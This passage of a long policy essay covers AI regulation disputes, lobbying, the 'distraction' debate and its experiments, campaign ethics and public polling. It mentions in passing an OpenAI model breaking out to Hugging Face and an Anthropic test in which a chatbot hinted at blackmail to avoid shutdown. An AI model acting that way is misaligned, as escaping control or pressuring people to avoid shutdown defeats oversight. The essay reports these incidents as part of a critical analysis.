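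A week later, Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that he would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

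The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups. A company trying to crush small rivals would hardly ask the state to exempt them, and a business with $500 million in revenue can afford to publish a document. SB 53 can't have given Anthropic much of an advantage over its large rivals, because several of them had already published safety protocols. A critic can still say that the law suited Anthropic, which had little new to do because it had had a published protocol since 2023.

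Sacks returned to the subject after Coxon resigned in September 2026, telling CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks suggested the resignation had been "orchestrated". Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion unless someone other than Anthropic orchestrated the resignation.

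Sacks has an alternative to licensing. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks worried companies should slow down without asking for anything in return, and that the law should discipline them through product liability, which lets people sue over harm a product has done. This avoids an approval process that incumbents could dominate, but it works badly for the largest risks because no company, and perhaps no insurer, could pay for a catastrophe.

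### Would Amodei's November plan protect Anthropic?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a much more demanding set of rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called for laws on risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Axios reported that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture" as well, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

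The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Testing, auditing and resident evaluators have fixed costs that favour big companies, unless Congress exempts small ones. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to build the next one. That would mostly slow the company with the strongest model, often Anthropic in late 2026, and give its rivals time to catch up. Open-ended government control of the pace is harder to judge, since it could keep the companies in their current order.

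Anthropic also accepted some of these burdens before any law required it to. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it adopted a 14-day wait of its own and put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Reuters pointed out that 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. Investors didn't seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. Investors may have expected the plan to help the company, but one morning's rise is weak evidence, since the shares had been below their $83 offer price only the week before.

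Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, objects to Amodei's role even if his fear is genuine. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written about the first version of the plan, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether an industry should police itself. Evidence about Amodei's motives doesn't resolve this objection, because a sincere person can still be the wrong one to write the rules for his competitors. Congress could resolve it by writing the law itself.

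### The draft bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing a few congressional offices a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) gives the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would examine the companies, which could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

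The angriest critics were people who take AI risk seriously. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July, and found it much weaker:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no official standards, so they would be tempted to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audit.
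- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do, but the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.
- The bill would override state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

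Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that escapes containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that some of Amodei's newer ideas weren't ready to become legal text. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would revise the part about state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) countered Cimino that a bill a company circulates shows what it is asking for.

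This is the best evidence that Anthropic's commercial interests shape what it asks of lawmakers, but it doesn't support Sacks's charge that the company uses fear to get burdensome rules that startups can't survive. The draft would have made audits cheap and made it hard to block dangerous models, which is closer to what Wei's experts feared. Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself from an administration that had already targeted it. The Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so it's understandable that the company would want a judge between itself and the government. Still, a reader who knew Anthropic only from Amodei's essays would have expected a stronger bill.

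### Companies on both sides

AI companies work against one another on regulation, although critics often say that "the industry" wants it, or uses talk of extinction to get it. The companies' letters, endorsements and election spending show them on opposing sides. US lobbying disclosures are little help, because they list the bills a company lobbied on but usually not which side it took.

In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic asked for changes and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year, Congress considered barring states from passing their own AI laws for ten years. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the idea. Anthropic opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. OpenAI's position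 is awkward for its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate in 2023 to create a federal agency to license powerful AI.

The largest sums have gone into super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes Leading the Future's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a group in Public First, an opposing network that favours regulation.

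| Company | Catastrophic risk | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Election money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warns of it often | Opposed | $20 million to the Public First network |
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement | Supported | Its president funds Leading the Future |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen mocks the warnings | Supported | A main funder of Leading the Future |
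| Meta | Senior figures have played it down | – | Its own super PAC in California, according to Particle News |

The clearest contest was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Bores (2026) recounted during the campaign that Leading the Future had promised to spend at least $10 million against him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an Intercept analysis of election filings, says the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. He lost in June, and said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

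Leading the Future was more cautious after that. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed lost in November. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency committees together and finds that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

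None of this clears Anthropic, which is also spending money to influence Congress. But a large part of the industry has treated AI-risk advocates as a threat to its business and paid to defeat their allies. Yandle's model fits these opponents of regulation just as well. They have their own Baptists, who sincerely believe that AI will cure diseases and make people richer, and investors who profit if Congress agrees, including Andreessen, who brought the model into the AI debate.

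The companies divide differently over other issues. Twenty-five companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026, but Anthropic didn't. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* reports that critics accused Anthropic of quietly lobbying for restrictions that would hurt its Chinese competitors, and that Amodei denied ever advocating a ban. Amodei does openly want the US to keep advanced chips from China. Parekh's next instalment describes how this puts him at odds with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Chip limits would help Anthropic more directly than SB 53 does, because they would slow down its rivals without adding any paperwork at home, so they give critics a better case for regulatory capture.

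### The distraction argument

The other political accusation is that the warnings distract from present harms. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender make it in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms that AI already does, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They argue that AI companies use talk of extinction to direct regulators toward imaginary scenarios. Their example is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023, which they call toothless. But those commitments also covered research on bias and privacy.

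Hanna and Bender's argument depends on the danger being imaginary, because nobody would call a real emergency a distraction. They thought it was imaginary because, in their view, language models cannot reason and understand nothing. That view has aged badly. Loss of control stopped being purely hypothetical when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though extinction remained hypothetical.

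Philip Ball, writing after the break-in, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He worries about fraud, child abuse images and deepfakes that subvert elections. He cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who warns that talk of extinction may, intentionally or not, be a convenient smokescreen for such harms. Ball also thinks such talk hides who is responsible. Reporters wrote that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball is right that "rogue AI" makes a company's mistake sound like a natural disaster. But California sued OpenAI over the break-in within four months, so the language didn't protect the company for long.

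*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, makes the distraction argument too, and one of the three is a Google vice president. If talk of extinction protected AI companies from scrutiny, it would be odd for one of their executives to argue against such talk in public.

Some philosophers reject the comparison itself. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't show that the discussion has no downsides. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* more directly addresses the downsides critics allege, which include more hype and the prominence of technology executives. For each, it examines whether it happened,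 whether the warnings caused it, and whether it took attention from present harms. It finds the claims about cause and lost attention poorly supported, though it grants that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well be a distraction.

### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people from the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

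Hoes and Gilardi split participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

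If the distraction argument is right, reading about extinction should make people less worried about immediate harms. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values for the number of hypotheses they tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
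|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
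| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and most of their ratings of immediate harm rose too. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The only result that fits the distraction argument came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the seriousness of immediate harm 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after the adjustment, and it did not appear in the larger third study.

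The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Hoes and Gilardi's summary of their results claims only that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, but their introduction and discussion are as definite as the title. The third study's estimate for seriousness and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 can be used to calculate a plausible range for the true change, from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The study therefore can't rule out a small distraction effect, but it makes a large one unlikely, at least right after people have read a few headlines.

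The rating scales are a bigger limitation. Participants could give every harm a high score, while a legislator with limited time for hearings has to choose among them. The early studies also asked people to rank harms and offered them a petition to sign. These measures come closer to a real choice, but the published analysis concentrates on the ratings. The experiments also measured the effect of a single exposure in early 2024, whereas readers in September 2026 saw such warnings for weeks. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

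### Lawmakers and funders

The bigger worry in the distraction argument was always the effect on institutions rather than individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open whether the warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave well-documented harms out of view.

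Existential risk reached the top of politics in 2023, when the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, but there is less sign that it pushed other subjects out. Biden's executive order that October dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as dangerous models, and the EU's AI Act also covers both kinds of harm. Some lawmakers explicitly put present harms first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. These examples don't answer another complaint in the same paper, that rich countries' fear of extinction encourages investment in AI while people in poorer countries suffer from it now.

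A few laws and one committee can't show what legislators would have done without warnings about extinction. To find out, researchers could count hearings, bills and research grants on each kind of harm before and after the warnings increased sharply in 2023. Grants probably matter most, because a foundation that moves money to preventing extinction may well take it from something else.

The best-documented recent threat to laws on present harms was the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have stopped states from passing new rules on deepfakes and discrimination as well as catastrophic risk. Hanna and Bender's allies and most AI-risk advocates had the same reason to oppose it. Two of its best-known supporters, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, disagree about whether AI could cause extinction.

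## Do AI-risk campaigners use manipulative methods?

Most groups that campaign about AI risk sell no AI, so critics attack their methods. Some of the criticism is fair. Campaigners have left inconvenient details out of frightening stories, and one paper from within the movement advises them to talk to the public about jobs and children, although many campaigners worry most about extinction. But the best-known groups say openly what they fear, and the best-documented cases of hidden sponsors are campaigns on the AI industry's side.

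### A test for manipulation

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups the main theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing people's reason, tricking them or putting pressure on them. Every theory has counterexamples. Nagging seems manipulative although it tricks nobody. Graphic pictures of smoking's effects don't obviously manipulate anyone, although they work on the emotions and may teach the viewer nothing new.

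*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a narrower definition that is easier to apply to a campaign. By this definition, influence is manipulative when someone hides it and uses it to exploit a weakness in how people make decisions. Open persuasion gives people reasons they can think about and reject.

Together these accounts suggest checking whether a campaign deceives its audience, hides who is paying for it or what they want, or bypasses people's judgement, for instance by exploiting a known bias. By this standard, appealing to fear is not manipulative in itself, as long as the campaigner believes the warning and gives reasons for it.

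Noggle describes a disagreement among philosophers that explains much of the quarrel over AI. Some, including Claudia Mills, think a manipulator has to know that the reasons they give are bad. Others think it is enough for the reasons to be bad. If Mills is right, Yudkowsky isn't manipulating anyone by predicting extinction, even if he turns out to be wrong, because he plainly believes it. On the other view, anyone who thinks extinction is a fantasy can call every warning about it manipulative. Mills's view is more useful here because it lets people judge a campaign before they know whether AI will kill everyone. But it excuses people who are sincere but careless. Michael Klenk's account covers them better, because he thinks people manipulate when they disregard whether their methods show the audience any good reasons.

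Sincerity can also make manipulation more tempting. Many philosophers accept that manipulation can be justified if it prevents a great enough harm. Noggle gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb. A campaigner who expects everyone on Earth to die could easily use the same reasoning to justify a misleading video.

### Paying online creators

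For about a decade, donors worried about AI mostly tried to persuade elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026, describes a newer effort to reach the general public through YouTube and TikTok.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays creators because, according to its founder, Andrea Miotti, there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and people now get much of their information from creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science series, got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since starting a programme for creators in 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application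 form.

The Inquirer does not report what any one video cost or whether sponsors approved scripts. It does report that the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for about a dozen experienced creators, required 60% of their content during that time to be about AI's effects on society. The rule did not specify what the creators should conclude, and the topic could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about jobs.

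Green's case also suggests that paying creators doesn't make them agree with the sponsor. After doing the paid post for ControlAI, he told reporters that he leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He had also interviewed critics of AI hype on his own channel without a sponsor. But viewers who trust Green heard a message that he doesn't fully accept, so they needed to know that a sponsor had paid for it.

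A funder can shape what creators say without giving instructions, by choosing whom to fund. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch tried to work out which videos gave the best value to Manifund, a platform that funds some of them. They multiplied viewing time by scores for the quality of the audience, how faithfully the video conveyed its message, and how well that message matched what the funders wanted people to hear. This is a sensible way to spend a charity's money, but a creator whose message departs from what the funders want can expect a lower score and perhaps no second grant.

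YouTube's rules deal with part of the disclosure problem. According to YouTube's *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels*, creators must declare sponsorships, and a label then appears at the start of the video. A viewer who sees the label on a ControlAI-sponsored video can look up what ControlAI wants. The rule applies less clearly to a grant for a whole channel than to a fee for one video, and viewers may never hear about such a grant unless the creator mentions it.

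The funder states its views openly. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, the page that invites creators to apply, accuses AI companies of "recklessly racing unchecked" toward systems they can't control, and tells creators that "top AI experts agree" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Some of the most eminent researchers signed a statement saying so in 2023, but others, such as Yann LeCun, think the idea is absurd, and the Inquirer reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. "Many top experts" would have been accurate. Creators who repeat the original wording will give their viewers a false impression of consensus.

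The most troubling example in the Inquirer's account is a video title. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety called Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot hinted that it might blackmail someone to avoid being switched off. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The title wasn't an invention, but he chose the word because it drew viewers, and people who saw only the title could easily have thought that a chatbot had tried to kill a real person. Spartz has since moved toward fictional scenarios of AI takeover, and says that such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Stories can help people grasp an unfamiliar danger, but someone who chooses them to evoke that emotion is at least trying to reach viewers before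 they start weighing evidence.

### Donors, films and journalism

Weiss-Blatt makes the fullest case against the campaigners. In 2023 she wrote on Techdirt that the worst "doomers" are those for whom panic is "their product, their main career, and their source of income". She pointed out that Elon Musk's foundation supplied €3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's €4 million budget for 2021. Her argument fairly answers the view that only companies gain from warnings, because campaigners whose salaries depend on alarm also have a reason to sustain it.

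In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) applies the argument to *The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened in US cinemas in March. The film presents Tristan Harris as standing between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, and ends with his call to action and a code that sends viewers to a website. She notes that Harris's Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. Viewers deserved to know that about someone the film treats as neutral, but Weiss-Blatt doesn't show that the institute paid for the film.

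She also accuses the film of spreading falsehoods, and her best example is the same blackmail experiment. The director asks whether anybody taught the model to blackmail people. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, answers that "it learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that Anthropic's researchers put the model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before getting that result. Ladish's answer can be literally true, since nobody had to train the model to blackmail, but it can still mislead viewers who don't know how much work went into the scenario. By the test above, leaving out that work is a deceptive omission, whether or not Ladish intended it.

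Another of her examples is weaker. Connor Leahy, who is associated with ControlAI, says in the film that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false because laws on consumer protection, discrimination and privacy already apply to AI. Leahy was exaggerating for effect, but he had a point, because those laws mostly govern what companies do with AI and he was talking about building it.

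The movement's biggest donors have a financial interest in AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, have funded much of the movement, and both were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Moskovitz's foundation declined to comment and Tallinn didn't respond. Anthropic also pays for some of the campaigning. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First's bipartisan political committee raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, in addition to the company's own gift to the network.

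Kokotajlo, who criticised OpenAI after leaving it, told the Inquirer that campaigners are not raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he also saw "a real risk" that many campaigners are too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. If he is right, the money from Anthropic and its investors may lead campaigners to soften their demands, which is nearly the opposite of what Weiss-Blatt fears.

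Donors also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism uses money from some of the same donors, including the Future of Life Institute, to place reporters in established newsrooms. It says its funders have no say in the coverage. Readers can't easily verify that, so the newsroom should tell them who pays the reporter. AI companies have financial ties to newsrooms too. The Inquirer's article includes a disclosure that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

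Critics sometimes also blame the campaigners' language for violence. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, did so after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and Weiss-Blatt did so in December 2025, after a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI renounced nonviolence and the group expelled him. These worries are serious, but an honest warning can also inspire a violent person, so the violence doesn't show that the warnings were manipulative. Weiss-Blatt also notes that Stop AI, unlike most of the movement, had no wealthy donors, so money can't explain why its language was among the most extreme.

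### The Seismic Foundation's message test

Campaigners have also studied which warnings work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public and that campaigners should begin with more familiar harms. Its two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety.

They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and so saw each message a little over three times on average. Each question asked which message was the most compelling and which the least, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything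 important. A score of zero means people picked a message as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

| Theme | Result | Groups that responded comparatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with little difference between messages | People aged 65 and over; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest people |
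| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low, largely because of one unpopular message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics". That is slightly too strong, given the youngest group's ranking, but the theme did come last or second to last in most of the other groups.

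Surveys in June 2025 covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues used the answers to sort people into 20 groups by attitude, and recommended two as the easiest to mobilise. One consists of educated city-dwellers who use AI and fear for their own jobs, and the other of affluent, socially progressive people who vote and sign petitions. Political campaigns routinely target people this way. It would become manipulative in Susser and colleagues' sense if campaigners used it to find and secretly exploit people's weaknesses, which involves much more than knowing that someone worries about their job.

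The message test shows which of these 18 sentences Americans preferred, but not whether any of them would make people act. The paper gives a reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would do so. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also measured only relative appeal, so even the lowest-ranked message could persuade many people. And it took place 11 months before Coxon's post, so messages about extinction may now rank higher.

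One passage in the paper comes close to recommending manipulation. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They say that people who hear about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot therefore think such deaths are more common than they may be. They then advise campaigners to use the heuristic by telling vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who knows that a story will mislead people about the numbers, and uses it partly for that reason, is exploiting a bias, even though the stories are true, the deaths matter, and nearly every charity appeals to donors through individual cases. Giving the numbers alongside the story would correct the false impression.

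### Is it honest to lead with jobs and children?

The paper raises a harder question for campaigners who mainly fear extinction. They would be starting with concerns they consider less important because those concerns persuade other people more effectively.

Campaigners can honestly emphasize a danger that isn't their main concern if they believe what they say about it. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, would forbid persuaders to use reasons they don't accept themselves. Someone who thinks chatbots endanger children doesn't break that rule by saying so, even if they fear extinction more. People often choose the reason that suits the listener. A doctor who is mainly worried about a patient's heart may get him walking by mentioning his bad back, which isn't deceptive if walking will help his back. Trippenbach and colleagues add that the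 same laws could both protect children and reduce the risk of extinction. A scandal over a child's death might lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later help prevent a catastrophe.

The objection is that the doctor and the patient want the same thing, while the campaigner and a worried parent may not. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that their strategy could stall at "shallow interventions" such as age restrictions on chatbots. A parent who joined the campaign to protect children might consider an age restriction a victory. If the campaigners then gave it up in exchange for stricter audits of the most advanced models, the parent would have good reason to feel used. Susser and colleagues say that people who discover they have been manipulated typically feel "played". Making the strategy public doesn't help much, since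 few parents will have read a research paper before they sign a petition.

Choosing which sincere concern to mention first seems honest enough, but concealing the main one does not. A petition about children could state on the same page that its organisers also fear extinction and want limits on advanced AI, so that parents who object could refuse to sign. A campaigner who privately doubts that AI will destroy many jobs, but says it will because the message tested well, would be deceiving people even by Claudia Mills's lenient standard.

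Ladish does the opposite of what Seismic recommends. He told an audience of creators that he starts conversations with strangers in bars and Ubers by saying, "I think we might all die." This may put some people off, but he is not hiding his real concern.

### Do pro-AI campaigns pass the same test?

AI companies and their allies also pay creators, and often pay more. *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* (Plunkett, 2026) cites a CNBC report of deals worth up to $600,000. A deal of that size equals what the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on all its creators in six months. If creators label the paid posts, they are ordinary advertising, which viewers know how to treat.

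Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, ran an influencer campaign that is harder to defend. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, summarising a WIRED investigation, reports that the campaign encouraged influencers to promote American AI and to describe China's progress as a danger to jobs, privacy and national security. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) says that the posts ran on TikTok and Instagram without disclosure, and that the campaign's contractors courted "left-of-center" influencers. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, so adjectives such as "deceptive" and "unethical" need discounting, but WIRED did the reporting.

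These posts relied on fear, as the extinction videos do, and the people behind them may sincerely fear China. When Leading the Future started, Fortune reported that it would oppose policies that might "enable China to gain global AI superiority", so its aim was public. But viewers apparently couldn't see that an organisation with this aim, and with money from AI investors, was behind the posts. The posts therefore fail the test on hidden sponsorship, even if every statement about China was true.

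A larger case came to light in November 2026. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers" or called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke". Only three of the articles were cautious about AI. Most of the posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them, though one influencer described their post as an ad and named Build American AI.

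The evidence for payment is indirect but fairly good. The influencers' links passed through a tracking address that only Urban Legend, a marketing company, appears to use, and Urban Legend's 2023 terms promised creators fees for results such as clicks. At least two dozen AI campaigns used links of this kind. The links don't show who hired Urban Legend, and the company declined to comment. Model Republic is linked to The Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, and *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) sensibly keeps the word "allegedly".

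On this evidence, pro-AI campaigns have done worse on disclosure than ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute, both of which spoke to reporters about their payments. But watchdogs and journalists went looking for the industry's hidden ads, while nobody seems to have checked the links and labels of every creator that AI-risk groups have funded, so the comparison rests partly on what those groups say about themselves.

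## What does the public think of the warnings and the people who give them?

Most Americans worry that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and most of those who worry also distrust the people who run AI companies. But pollsters seem to have rarely asked whether people think the warnings are sincere or a way to sell AI, so nobody knows how widely the public shares the critics' main suspicion.

### How many people fear that AI could end humanity?

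Several pollsters asked about the danger in the weeks after Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and a little over half of these were "very" concerned. Two weeks earlier, Politico had published a poll in which 63% saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity. Pakistan's Express News (2026) reports that the poll sampled 2,064 adults, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the risk they saw as a "moderate risk".

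CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported a poll in which most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could mean disasters much smaller than extinction. The poll also found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down rather than stop.

Polls from before September gave lower figures for extinction itself. YouGov (2026) found in the spring that 45% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. But worry about AI was already common in May 2023, when 61% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI could threaten the future of civilisation (cited in Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I*).

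| Poll | When | Sample | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, cited by Reason | May 2023 | 4,415 US adults | AI could threaten the future of civilisation | 61% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 45% |
| The Argument, reported by Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
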